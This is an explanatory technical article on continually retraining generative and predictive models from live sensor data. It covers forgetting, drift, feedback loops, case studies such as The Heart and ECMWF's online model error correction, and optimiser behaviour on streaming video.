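# Retraining generative models continuously on live sensor data

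## What changes when a generative model trains on a live stream?

A generative model learns the distribution of its data (which values occur, how often, and in what combinations) and can produce new samples or predictions from it. Engineers usually train one on a fixed, shuffled dataset and then stop updating its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Online retraining updates those weights repeatedly, for example after each reading or every night, as new data arrive from sources such as a camera, a building's monitors or a robot's instruments.

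There is little published evidence on complete systems of this kind. One artwork, installed in a Melbourne building, has a documented nightly training cycle. Most other knowledge comes from experiments on robots and recorded video, mathematical work on models that train on their own output, and calculations small enough to do by hand.

### From a reading to a changed weight

A single office temperature sensor that reports every ten minutes can show most of the mechanics. Suppose the model of its readings has two weights, an average of 21°C and a spread of 1.5°C. Drawing random values from a bell curve with that centre and width produces artificial temperature readings, so this is a generative model, though a crude one because it doesn't represent the difference between morning and afternoon.

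Larger models differ mainly in how they produce a sample. An autoencoder compresses each example into a short code and reconstructs the example from that code. Generative versions can also decode a new code into a new example. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, one to make imitations and the other to tell them from real data. A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines it in small steps until it resembles the data. A next-frame predictor takes the latest frames of a video and outputs the frames likely to follow.

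All of them learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. For the office sensor, let m be the model's average, x the newest reading, and the loss ½(x − m)². The slope of this loss with respect to m is m − x, and a gradient step moves m a little way against the slope:

m(new) = m + g(x − m)

The update gain g is the fraction of the gap between the newest reading and the model's estimate that one update closes. If the model's estimate is an average m = 21, a reading of 23 with g = 0.1 moves the average to 21.2. A neural network makes the same kind of correction by adjusting millions of weights at once. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (Carreira, King and colleagues, 2023) describes this cycle for video. The model takes in four frames and predicts four later ones, then the program compares the predicted and actual pixels, computes the gradient of the loss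 for every weight, changes the weights, and moves along the stream. The gain of such a network depends on the step size, the architecture and the input. Engineers don't set it directly, but they can measure it by comparing the prediction before and after an update.

Unlike conventional training, online retraining has no final step. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a guide to the machine-learned weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes conventional training, in which many repetitions reduce the error and the resulting weights become the forecasting algorithm.

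### What a fixed dataset supplies

Standard training assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging distribution, a condition known as i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Shuffling a stored dataset approximates this condition. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish "natural streams", which sensors generate in real time, from artificial ones, where a program reads a very large dataset piece by piece. Shuffling the data before training is possible in principle for an artificial stream but not for a natural one, because its future readings do not exist yet.

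Training on data in the order it arrives, instead of shuffling it, can cause forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. Suppose the office in the sensor example stays at 18°C for twelve hours and then at 24°C for the next twelve, with g = 0.1. If the day's 144 readings arrive in random order, m stays around 21, typically within 0.7 of a degree. If they arrive in their true order, the 72 warm readings pull m from 18 to 23.997, and by the end of the day the model generates only warm readings. Real networks have a further problem with ordered data. Carreira and colleagues found that consecutive gradients point in strongly related directions on a continuous video, unlike on shuffled clips, and that a standard training set-up performed poorly on the continuous video. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) measured how alike the images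 are within one batch, the group of examples used for a single update. On a scale where identical images score 1, a batch from a walking tour of London averaged 0.665 and a batch of shuffled photographs 0.004. A common remedy is replay, which mixes past data into current training. The past data can be stored or regenerated by a model (generative replay).

A stored dataset also allows repeated passes. Bifet, Hammer and Schleif (2019), in *Recent trends in streaming data analysis*, pointed out that standard deep learning needs several passes. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing continual learning methods, treats the single-pass stream as the realistic case, partly because privacy rules can forbid keeping raw data for long. A model that sees each example only once may remain undertrained, especially on rare events. Suppose a heating fault produces one reading of 31°C while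 m is 21. The update raises m to 22. After 22 further readings of 21°C, which take less than four hours, m is back to 21.1 and the fault has almost no effect on the weights. Training on a stored file would have used that reading again on every pass. Many systems compromise with a memory window, a stretch of recent data that they keep for training and then discard.

The training objective also changes. The Lamarr Institute's *Learning From Data Streams*, an introduction from January 2026, gives a formula for the difference, in which ordinary training minimises the expected loss under one distribution, while stream learning minimises the sum of expected losses under a sequence of distributions, one for each moment. The distribution can shift because the environment changes (world drift), as when the office cools in winter, or because the sensor changes (sensor drift), as when an ageing thermometer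 reads half a degree high in an unchanged room. A model becomes outdated if it adapts too slowly and fits noise if it adapts too quickly. Bifet and colleagues call the choice between slow and fast adaptation essentially ill-posed when the type of drift is unknown, since the readings alone are not enough to tell whether a deviation is structure or accident. They also note that under drift, online learning can beat training on the whole archive, which yields one model fitted to an average of all periods. That advantage lasts only while the network can still learn, and long training can itself cause loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn anything new.

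Evaluation is also harder on a stream. With a fixed dataset, engineers set aside a test set and tune settings such as the step size before the main training begins. On a stream, as Bifet and colleagues observe, those settings have to be chosen or adapted as the data arrive. The usual substitute for a test set is test-then-train, in which the model predicts the next reading, the program scores the prediction, and then the model trains on that reading. The resulting score can be misleadingly high. Office temperatures barely change in ten minutes, so a rule that repeats the last value scores very well. Carreira and colleagues tested a similar baseline on indoor video, where the task was to label the objects in upcoming frames. The baseline received no images and repeated the most frequent recent labels, yet on the shorter prediction horizon it scored 0.547 against 0.463 for their trained network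 (1 would be perfect overlap with the true labels). They therefore report in-stream error, measured on the stream the model is learning from, separately from out-of-stream error, measured on data it never trains on. Engineers can also compare the model with a frozen copy, a saved version whose weights no longer change.

Finally, the model's outputs may change a live stream, unlike a file of last year's temperatures. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem and summarized it as "the prediction influences the target". If the office model controls the heating, its errors affect the readings that later train it, and a wrong prediction can lead to readings that seem to confirm it.

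### What "live" can mean

People call a generative system "live" when it does any of three things with a new sensor reading, such as 23°C. It can use the reading to update the model's weights, which is online retraining. It can pass the reading to a finished model that forecasts the next hour, leaving the weights unchanged. Or it can add the reading to a list of recent readings that the finished model consults. To distinguish retraining from the other two, an operator can clear all the buffers, give the system exactly the same input as last week with the same random seed, and compare the outputs. If they differ and nobody has installed a new version, the weights have changed.

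Weather forecasting is a large-scale example of feeding live data to a frozen model. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the centre trained its current ensemble model on data up to 2024, using 32 processors for about a week, and put it into service on 12 May 2026. It issues 51 forecasts four times a day. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, describe each forecast as an outcome from a learned distribution, so the system fits the definition of a generative model. Every run starts from ECMWF's latest analysis of the atmosphere. The previous version had served since 1 July 2025, so roughly 1,250 fresh analyses passed through one set of weights before ECMWF replaced them.

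Live input is easier to mistake for live training in art installations. *Unsupervised*, Refik Anadol's work at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, generated images that shifted with the surrounding light, movement, sound and weather, according to MoMA's *Refik Anadol* (2022). The model had already been trained, so visitors affected which images appeared but didn't change the network itself. NAB Amplify, a media-industry outlet, reports that training took three weeks, after which data from a lobby camera and a weather station steered the output in real time. Refik Anadol Studio describes the work as moving through the latent space of a trained GAN, the range of internal codes from which the network makes its images.

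Updating a memory or context is a subtler case, because the system's behaviour does depend on its recent input. *Depth Pro 2* (2026), a model that estimates distances from video, can process each frame as it arrives while keeping intermediate results from a fixed number of earlier frames. New results replace the oldest, and the weights do not change. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat parameters, external memory and context as different places where a system can store what it learns. Test-time training changes some weights while a model is in use, so it belongs under parameters in their division and counts as online retraining here.

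*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep learning through its memory without changing the base model, and that an experience is much harder to delete or trace once training has spread it across the weights. If an operator finds that a sensor was faulty on Tuesday, Tuesday's readings can be deleted quickly if they are stored in a list. Updating the weights also makes earlier test results out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model's benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one specific set of weights, so after an update they describe a model that is no longer running. The argument for changing the weights anyway is that context has a hard limit, as Hou and colleagues stress, and compressing what falls outside it loses information. For example, a buffer that holds two weeks of office temperatures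 has no January readings in July.

### How often to update

*StreamTTO* (2026), which also estimates depth in video, is among the fastest to update, optimising part of its network at every incoming frame. For each frame, it extracts features once, runs a chosen number of optimisation passes over a short window, and produces the output. If the window, resolution and model size are fixed, the computation per frame does not grow with the length of the stream.

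Updating a model more often can help it fit the current stream but make it perform worse on other streams. Carreira and colleagues compared updating after every four-frame step with accumulating gradients and updating every sixteenth step, or about every two and a half seconds of video. On the object-labelling task, the slower schedule lowered their larger network's in-stream score from 0.457 to 0.302 but raised its out-of-stream score from 0.251 to 0.280.

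*Can a building have a heart*, by Joukhadar, Walton and colleagues, describes a nightly training schedule for the Melbourne artwork. Such a schedule restores part of what training on a live stream loses, because a program can shuffle the day's stored readings and go over them many times. The target still changes, though, and a fault at nine in the morning does not affect the weights until after midnight. How fast a model follows the world depends on how often it updates as well as on the gain. At g = 0.1, about seven updates close half of a gap, which takes a little over an hour if each ten-minute reading triggers an update, or a week if each night's average does.

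Some models need retraining far less often. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) defines "continuous retraining" as retraining after every new data point, which is the most expensive option and in theory the most accurate. Yet *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that retraining every 21 to 30 days was reasonable for daily data and cut computing costs by up to 75%. That interval does not carry over to sensor data, because retail demand has no equivalent of the sudden change in a camera's view when it turns a corner. Still, the finding means that anyone who wants to update a model every minute has to show why that is necessary.

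### The loop and its two return paths

Whatever the schedule, data move through such a system along the top line of the diagram, and the output can return along either of the lower lines.

```
WORLD  -->  SENSOR  -->  DATA STORE  -->  MODEL  -->  OUTPUT
  ^                          ^                          |
  |                          +- through the data store -+
  |                                                     |
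  +----------------- through the world -----------------+
```

A model's output can return to it through the data store whenever generated data are saved among the training data. Suppose the office sensor drops out for an hour and the model fills the gap with six plausible readings. If the program saves them with the rest, the self-generated share of that day's data, written α, is 6 out of 144, or about 4%. Generative replay mixes generated data into the training data deliberately. Labeling every generated value before it is mixed with the measured ones is enough to keep generated values out of later training.

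Labelling generated data does not help when a model's output changes the environment its sensors measure, because every reading is still a genuine measurement. If the output sets the heating, and raising it by one degree raises the next sensor reading by 0.3 of a degree, the loop gain, k, is 0.3. The output can also change what gets measured. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes sampling loops, in which decisions shift which groups appear in later training data. A robot that aims its own camera similarly influences what the camera records.

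Producing output does not by itself create either path. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) states the condition for automated decisions: if the data added for retraining do not depend on the decision, the model is not in such a feedback loop. For example, a temperature forecast that nobody acts on and no program stores for training does not reach the training data by either path. ECMWF's model uses its own predictions as input as it steps through a 15-day forecast, but this happens within a single run and does not change the weights.

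When a path through the world does exist, the world usually keeps changing for its own reasons too. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture, which with w for their mixing weight reads

D(t, θ) = (1 − w)·D(θ) + w·P(t)

where θ stands for the model's weights, D(θ) for the data that the model's own influence produces, and P(t) for the part that shifts regardless of it. In the office, D(θ) is the heating and P(t) is the weather. Telling them apart from the log alone is harder than the formula suggests. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves for a simple linear model that two successive rounds of retraining reveal the strength of the model's influence if everything else holds still, and that the same calculation fails, without further assumptions, once the surroundings vary as well.

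Both return paths can also operate at once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a generator whose outputs change what people like, while those people choose which outputs it trains on next.

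## What do systems of this kind look like in practice?

The Melbourne artwork, *The Heart*, hangs in the foyer of Melbourne Connect, a University of Melbourne building the size of a city block. The artist Robert Walton proposed it in 2019 with a team that included Zaher Joukhadar, a data specialist at the university. AI training began in February 2022 and the work launched publicly on 4 April 2023, according to Walton's project page, *The Heart*. According to the University of Melbourne's *The Heart*, the work should run for at least 42 years, until the building's current lease ends. At one training session a night, that would come to about 15,300 sessions.

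Visitors see a ten-metre outline of a human heart, made of brass rods, brick fragments and 10,000 white LEDs around a red neon tube. The neon pulses, and waves of light spread through the LEDs at a speed that depends on the building's sensors. Public information about how the system learns comes from its makers, mainly from a short abstract and a diagram for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and from Walton's writing.

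### From sensor readings to a pulse

About 4,800 sensors measure carbon dioxide, humidity, temperature, light, movement and room occupancy. In the essay *The Heart*, Walton recounts that getting access to the data took several years of negotiation involving the university's lawyers. The team then found that the sensors took readings at different times, sometimes fifteen minutes apart.

At 11:59 pm a program gathers the day's readings into a table. In the diagram by Joukhadar and colleagues, the table measures about 144 × 4,800, or 691,200 values. That corresponds to one row every ten minutes, with one value per sensor in each row. A sensor that reports every fifteen minutes supplies only 96 readings a day, so for about a third of its entries the program must repeat a value, estimate one or leave a blank. The diagram doesn't show which. Visitors who touch a brass sensor for ten seconds also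 add their heartbeat to the training data.

The program normalises the values so that a carbon dioxide reading of 800 doesn't outweigh a temperature of 21. It keeps the last M days of readings in memory and drops the oldest day when a new one comes in. Overnight, the GAN continues its training on the stored readings, and an algorithm called Isomap draws a simplified map of them.

Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced in 2000, treats each row of 4,800 values as one point. It links every point to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between any two points along the shortest chain of links. It then maps the points in a few dimensions so that straight-line distances match the chain distances as closely as possible. Suppose a day's readings form a horseshoe, with the cold, empty building at dawn at one tip and the warm, empty building at midnight at the other. If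 the tips are 2 units apart in a straight line but 10 along the curve, Isomap places them about 10 units apart. The map preserves the path of the readings through the day, whereas a linear projection could place dawn and midnight close together.

The makers call the resulting shape the baseline manifold. If the artist sets the map to three dimensions, the sculpture can display the shape directly in its lights, for example first thing in the morning. During the day, the program places new readings on the same map. Readings from an ordinary day should fall on or near the baseline, while those taken during a conference, when rooms are unusually full, appear as outliers or a separate cluster.

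Walton writes that readings outside the learned shape count as a surprise and make the pulse faster. Joukhadar and colleagues describe a different rule, modelled on how the body regulates blood pressure, in which unusually high readings across the building raise the pulse much as exercise raises a person's heart rate. A conference would raise the pulse under both rules. If a fire alarm emptied the building on a weekday, the readings would be far from the usual shape but low, so the pulse would rise under Walton's rule but not under the other. The installation may combine the two. Walton also writes that the team translated blood pressure into "data pressure", but doesn't explain how that relates to surprise.

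### Why there is a GAN

The lights have no new measurement to respond to for most of any ten-minute interval. Walton explains that the team added the GAN to fill these gaps by predicting the sensors' next readings. The GAN generates artificial sets of readings, and the program puts them on the map alongside the real ones. Its output is mostly noise early in training, so the artist can switch off the generated readings during the day. Joukhadar and colleagues consider the GAN converged when the daytime shape, including the generated points, lines up with the baseline. However, two sets of points can overlap on a three-dimensional map and still differ in the dimensions it leaves out.

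A reading generated to fill a gap must be plausible for that particular time. An ordinary GAN generates samples from random numbers alone, so its sample for 10:07 has no connection to what the sensors reported at 10:00. To anticipate the next reading, the network would need the latest readings or the time of day as an extra input, and neither Walton nor Joukhadar and colleagues mention one. Without it, the GAN could produce a believable state of the building that belonged to a different hour.

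The diagram shows only real readings entering the memory. If the program follows it, the self-generated share α is zero even on days when the GAN is running, meaning the network never trains on its own output. The artwork probably also has little physical effect on the readings it later receives. None of the makers' descriptions mentions it controlling heating or ventilation, though its lights might attract people to the foyer, where other sensors would register them.

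### Many readings, few days

The dataset is effectively smaller than its 691,200 daily values suggest, because consecutive rows differ very little and neighbouring rooms tend to warm up and fill up together. If M were 30, the memory would hold 20.7 million values but only four or five Mondays and perhaps one conference. It would have 4,320 rows, which is fewer than the number of sensors; rows outnumber sensors only from the 34th day. A large GAN could nearly memorise this data without learning how the building behaves on days that have not yet been recorded.

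A longer memory would help, but standard Isomap works with the distance between every pair of points, and there are about 9.3 million pairs in thirty days of data and about 1.4 billion in a year. A memory of weeks or a few months is therefore more plausible than one of several years, unless the program drops some of the rows first.

The makers' accounts differ on what happens to older days, which the value of M would also help to settle. In the diagram, a day is gone from memory once it leaves the M-day window, with the label "It forgets". Walton instead describes each night's manifold as "merged with the previous days' manifolds". Joukhadar and colleagues write in their abstract that the display combines current readings with a learned pattern of typical activity at the same time on previous days, and that this pattern changes gradually. In *Imagining a building with heart*, Conlon (2020)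 interviewed the team almost three years before the launch, when the plan was for the system to both remember and forget the details of each day overnight.

The choice would affect what visitors see. Say M is 30 and students crowd the building for an exam week in June. With a strict window, those readings have left the memory by the end of July, and a similar week in November counts as a surprise. If the program merges old maps into new ones, some of the June readings stay in the baseline, and the November week raises the pulse less. Merging would also require aligning the maps, because separate Isomap fits can come out rotated or mirrored relative to each other, and none of the accounts describes how the program does this. The GAN may also retain traces of days that the memory has dropped, because it carries its weights over from one night to the next.

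The makers have not published M, the GAN's architecture, any figure for its error, or how far from the baseline a reading must fall to count as a surprise. Walton's more recent posts add little detail. *Five Metalogues* (2025) describes the installation as operating and repeats the planned 42-year lifespan, and *Heart to Heart* says it "beats perpetually". Neither post mentions nights when training failed, sensors that broke or were replaced, or whether the generated readings have improved since 2022. The documentation is good evidence that a team can build a nightly retraining cycle around a building's sensors, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the model has learned.

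### Was *Unsupervised* training live?

Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised* ran at MoMA from 19 November 2022 to 29 October 2023. In most accounts, live data from the lobby and the weather only steered the output of an already trained network, and NAB Amplify quotes a journalist who compared these inputs to a joystick. But NVIDIA's *MoMA Installation Marks Breakthrough for AI Art* (2022), taken literally, describes online retraining. The company, which supplied the hardware, writes that Anadol used a server with its A100 chips "to train the model in real time", while a second machine turned the model into graphics for the display.

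The literal reading may be wrong. ActuIA, a technology news site, reports that the three weeks of training ran on an NVIDIA DGX Station with A100 chips. NVIDIA mentions the same family of hardware, so the company's blog may have described the training and the exhibition as if they were one event.

The network's design is a stronger reason to doubt that it learned from its sensors. Refik Anadol Studio explains that the GAN learned from 138,151 images in the museum's collection. A GAN needs real examples of what it imitates, in this case pictures of artworks, so a visitor's movement or the wind speed over Manhattan could not serve as an example. If the server did keep training during the exhibition, it was most likely making further passes over the museum's archive while the lobby data steered the output. That would change the weights over time, but the model would not be learning from the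 sensor data.

*The Heart* differs in this respect because its GAN imitates sensor readings, so each day in the building produces new training examples. Comparing the weights of the *Unsupervised* model from the first and last days of the exhibition would show whether it was retrained in between, but none of the accounts mentions such a comparison.

### Correcting a weather model as observations arrive

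Neither artwork has error figures, but they are available for a weather forecasting system with a similar update cycle and a different purpose. Alban Farchi and colleagues, working with ECMWF, trained a neural network to correct errors in the centre's physics-based forecast model, which is separate from its machine-learned AIFS models. The network returns a single correction for a given state of the atmosphere and draws no samples, so it is not generative.

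The training takes place within data assimilation, the procedure by which forecasters estimate the current state of the atmosphere. They start from the previous forecast and look for a nearby state from which the model would best reproduce the observations made over a window of, typically, 12 hours. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2022), in *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework*, added the network's weights to the quantities that this search adjusts. It minimises

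J(p, x) = ½‖x − x_b‖² + ½‖p − p_b‖² + ½ Σ ‖y_k − ŷ_k(p, x)‖²

Here x is the state of the atmosphere at the start of the window and p is the network's weights, while x_b and p_b are the values carried over from the previous window. The observations at time k are y_k, and ŷ_k is the corrected model's prediction of them. Each term is scaled by the error the forecasters expect in that quantity. If they expect only a small error in the weights, the search keeps p close to p_b.

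With a single weight that the sensor measures directly, minimising the last two terms gives the same update as the office thermometer, with a gain of

g = s² / (s² + r²)

where s is the expected error in the weight and r the expected error in the observation. An s of 0.5 and an r of 1.5 give g = 0.1. In this system, then, engineers control the speed of learning by stating how far they trust the existing weights.

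The 2022 experiment used a small simulated atmosphere with 1,600 variables and a network of 386 weights. The researchers first trained the network on stored data, then updated it after each simulated day, and repeated the experiment 128 times. Within a few updates, short-range forecasts were better than those from the pre-trained network. Errors for forecasts eight to ten days ahead rose at first and fell only after several dozen updates. Preliminary tests also suggested that the method quickly diverges for networks with many weights unless s is small, but a small s makes them learn slowly.

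Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues (2024), in *Online model error correction with neural networks*, moved to ECMWF's full physics model and a network with 1,214,876 weights. They pre-trained the network on 1,370 days of data from January 2017 to October 2020, then let it learn from each 12-hour window in the summer of 2022. Compared with the same network frozen after pre-training, continued learning reduced temperature errors by up to 30% above roughly 16 kilometres, where the physics model has large biases that change slowly and predictably. Continued learning had almost no effect lower down when the researchers checked the forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses. Of the three values of s they tried, 0.0005 worked best. The network showed signs of overfitting at 0.001 and changed too little to matter at 0.0001.

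Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026), in *Batched NN 4D-Var*, got a less encouraging result from a longer trial, which ran the updates in chronological order through ten months of 2024. In the most successful version, they took the starting state from ECMWF's archive, so that only the weights could change, and lengthened the window to 48 hours to give the physics model's errors more time to grow and become visible. Forecasts made during the trial, each using the newest weights, had errors more than 10% lower than the uncorrected model's on a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns, up to three days ahead.

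That number overstates how well the method would perform in a live service, because a 48-hour window contains observations made after the forecast's start time, which a live service would not yet have. With 12-hour windows, the forecasts were generally worse than those of the network that stopped learning after pre-training, although that network had a small advantage because its forecasts started from a higher-resolution analysis.

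The researchers then saved the weights at intervals, froze each copy and tested it on forecasts throughout 2025. In all three sequential versions, the longer the network had trained, the worse it did. In *Hybrid models at ECMWF*, a set of slides from March 2026, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues suggest that this is because the physics model's errors vary with the season, and weights trained in sequence may retain only the recent past. The test is hard on a system of this kind, because a service that kept updating would not use last November's weights in July. Still, it shows that ten months of sequential learning had not taught the network anything general about the physics model's errors.

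When Farchi and colleagues divided 2024 into 183 windows, drew them in random order and averaged the updates from eight windows at a time, errors on the 2025 forecasts fell as training went on. A run with one window per update also tended to improve, though less steadily. The sequential and shuffled runs all used an s of 0.001, the value that had shown signs of overfitting in the 2024 experiment, so the order of the data is a better explanation for the sequential run's failure than the size of the updates.

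However, this fix means the model no longer learns from a live stream, because windows can be drawn at random from a whole year only after that year's data has been stored. The researchers still call the method online, following a convention where the word means that the physics model takes part in training, but in the sense used here it is ordinary training on an archive. They also switched the correction off between 30° north and 30° south, where it made forecasts worse, and they present the method as a possible future candidate for operational use.

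## Can a network learn from readings that hardly differ?

Drawing windows at random from a year's archive made the weather correction work, but a model that updates its weights while a camera is filming has only the last few seconds or minutes of video, and most of those frames are nearly identical. Networks can learn under these conditions, and some learn nearly as well as they do from shuffled data. However, most of the evidence comes from recorded video, and from networks that recognise or predict things rather than generate samples.

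### How similar readings push the weights too far

When batches are random draws from a dataset, each gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset, and the noise largely cancels over many updates. On a stream, a hundred gradients in a row may all be computed from readings of the same kitchen wall. These gradients are similar, but they can all point in the wrong direction for the rest of the data.

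Momentum makes this worse. Many optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, keep a velocity v that combines the newest gradient with a fading sum of earlier ones. For the office thermometer, with a momentum of μ, the update becomes

v(new) = μv + g(x − m)

m(new) = m + v(new)

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto compare momentum to a heavy ball rolling over a surface. The ball picks up speed where the gradients point the same way, and opposing gradients cancel. This helps with shuffled data, because a direction that persists over many random batches is probably right for the whole dataset. On a stream, the gradients may keep pointing the same way only because the camera hasn't moved.

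If every gradient were identical, a momentum of μ = 0.9 would eventually make each step ten times as long, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. Suppose the office readings jump from 18°C to 24°C and stay there, with g = 0.1. Without momentum, the model's average climbs to 21.7°C after nine readings. With μ = 0.9, it passes 24°C on the fifth reading and reaches 27.6°C on the ninth, although the sensor has never reported more than 24°C. If g is divided by ten to compensate, the average still overshoots by 0.9°C.

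This overshoot dies away once the readings settle. Banman, Peet-Pare and colleagues (2022), in *Resonance in Weight Space*, showed that momentum can also cause oscillations that keep growing. They studied a linear model whose correct weights θ* never change, while the average of its inputs moves up and down. For a small step size η, the weights θ approximately follow

θ″ + ((1 − μ)/√η)·θ′ + B(t)·(θ − θ*) = 0

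This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The middle term is friction, and B(t) is the spring's stiffness, which depends on the inputs at time t. With shuffled data, B is constant. If B rises and falls at certain rates, it adds energy to the motion, and the network's weights diverge exponentially. High momentum makes this more likely because it lowers the friction. With η at 0.01, raising μ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the friction term from 1 to 0.1.

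In simulations of the simplest case, the weights diverged where the theory predicted. A small neural network didn't diverge, but it fitted badly when the average input switched every 5 to 40 updates. Adam, the most common optimizer for neural networks, also did worse at some switching rates without diverging. Banman and colleagues used only synthetic data, so nobody yet knows whether a building's daily cycle or a robot's vibrations could cause the same effect.

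### One long video, four frames at a time

Research on real video started with Carreira and colleagues, who trained networks to predict upcoming frames, depth or object labels from 24 hours of footage at a batch size of one, and tested them on three and a half hours of separate video. They made the footage by joining videos end to end. The median video length was about nine minutes in Ego4D, a collection of head-camera recordings, and one minute in ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans.

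The gradients were about as large and variable as on shuffled video, and differed noticeably only in pointing in more similar directions. Across eight combinations of task, network and prediction distance, the optimizer RMSProp clearly beat Adam and its variants. Both RMSProp and Adam divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, but Adam adds momentum. Lowering the momentum of AdamW, a popular variant of Adam, partly closed the gap. This fits the researchers' suggestion that momentum accelerates the weights in a direction that suits only the current scene.

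Engineers usually shrink the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, as training goes on. Shrinking it here improved performance on separate video but significantly hurt performance on the stream, where the network had as much to adapt to in the last hour as in the first. Carreira and colleagues therefore kept the rate constant.

The interval between updates affected frame prediction as well as object labelling. The table gives the average pixel error on Ego4D (lower is better). One step is four frames, so 64 steps are about ten seconds of video. The larger network is a vision transformer (ViT) and the smaller one is a U-Net.

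| Steps per update | ViT, in-stream | ViT, out-of-stream | U-Net, in-stream | U-Net, out-of-stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .035 | .076 | .036 | .095 |
| 4 | .037 | .062 | .038 | .051 |
| 16 | .039 | .046 | .037 | .047 |
| 64 | .047 | .044 | .039 | .042 |

Updating the ViT every 64 steps instead of every step raised its in-stream error from .035 to .047 and cut its out-of-stream error from .076 to .044. The U-Net's in-stream error rose much less, and its out-of-stream error more than halved. Each update on the slower schedule covers ten seconds of video, which contain more varied views than a sixth of a second, but the slower schedule also makes only one sixty-fourth as many updates. Either difference could explain these results, and the experiment can't separate them.

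Longer intervals between updates helped only up to a point. For labelling objects in ScanNet, both networks scored best out-of-stream when they updated every 16 steps. Networks that updated more often tended to label objects that weren't there in unrelated clips, which Carreira and colleagues attribute to strong priors about what the current scene contains.

Their final streaming recipe combined RMSProp, a constant learning rate, less frequent updates and a network pretrained on shuffled video. They compared it with a standard recipe that received shuffled data, also at a batch size of one. When predicting four steps ahead on Ego4D, the streaming recipe had a slightly lower in-stream error (.055 against .057) but a higher out-of-stream error (.066 against .056). On most of the other tasks, the two recipes' out-of-stream errors were closer.

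However, the streaming recipe had better pretraining, and it did best when the researchers gave it shuffled data, so training on the frames in order still hurt performance. Pretraining also had a large effect. On Ego4D, a ViT that started from random weights had errors of .074 in-stream and .105 out-of-stream, compared with .036 and .043 for the pretrained one. Much of the successful network's performance on video therefore came from pretraining, which used ordinary shuffled data.

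### Subtracting what recent gradients have in common

Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, kept the data in order and changed the optimizer. The team included several of the researchers from the earlier study. Their method removes from each gradient the part that repeats the recent ones. Let h be the new gradient and c a running average of earlier gradients. An update then has four steps:

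1. Compute h from the newest batch.
2. Find the part of h that lies along c and subtract it: u = h − (h·c / c·c)·c.
3. Update the average with the original gradient: c(new) = 0.9c + 0.1h.
4. Pass u to an ordinary optimizer, such as AdamW, in place of h.

For example, take a network with two weights, where c is (1, 0) and h is (0.9, 0.3). Subtracting the shared part, (0.9, 0), from h leaves a u of (0, 0.3), which is about a third as long as h. The optimizer stops pushing the first weight in the direction it has been moving and updates the second instead. On shuffled data, h and c are usually almost at right angles already, so the subtraction changes little.

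The method has a drawback when repetition carries information. A room that warms steadily also produces gradients that point in similar directions. In the office model, if m were the only weight, every gradient would lie along c. After the first update, u would always be zero and the model would never track the warming. A large network can move in many other directions, but the subtraction could still slow its response to lasting world drift. Han and colleagues did not test for this separately.

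They tried the method on three ways of learning from video. The most dramatic result came from DoRA, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and was then trained on a walking tour of Venice lasting 1 hour and 50 minutes. Before the Venice training, a simple nearest-neighbour test on its internal codes classified 74.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. One pass through the video in order with plain AdamW reduced that to 1.8%. The new orthogonal version of the optimizer prevented this collapse, but accuracy still fell to 51.8%.

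The gains were smaller for VideoMAE, which hides patches of a video and learns to reconstruct them. With about 220,000 short videos of people handling objects, training on shuffled clips gave 54.9% accuracy in recognising actions. Training on the videos in order gave 46.1% with AdamW and 48.0% with the orthogonal version.

For predicting frames on Ego4D, the orthogonal version cut the in-stream error from .034 to .031 and the out-of-stream error from .026 to .023. To check whether this improvement came only from taking smaller steps, Han and colleagues shrank AdamW's learning rate whenever consecutive gradients agreed. That cut the errors to .033 and .025, about a third of the improvement. On ScanNet, the orthogonal version made almost no difference.

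The same tests weaken the case against momentum. When Han and colleagues reran the earlier RMSProp set-up, its Ego4D errors were .032 and .026, hardly better than AdamW's. On ScanNet, its out-of-stream error was .041, higher than AdamW's .033. The rerun's Ego4D errors were also far lower than those in the original experiment with the same pretrained network. Han and colleagues don't explain the difference, so error figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

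Accuracy also depended on batch size. With VideoMAE batches of 128 clips instead of 512, and proportionally more updates, plain AdamW gave 49.2%, more than either optimizer gave with the larger batches. Adding the subtraction then lowered accuracy to 47.9%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet classification by 1.3 percentage points, so it is not a safe default when the data are already varied.

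In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea for game-playing programs that learn from each moment once and then discard it. They added a second objective, predicting the network's own codes for coming frames, and subtracted the repeated part of that objective's gradient. With one learning algorithm, the second objective alone helped a lot, and the subtraction raised the mean score on 26 Atari games from 1.13 to 1.25, where 1 is human level. The average of the middle half of the results rose only from 0.61 to 0.62.

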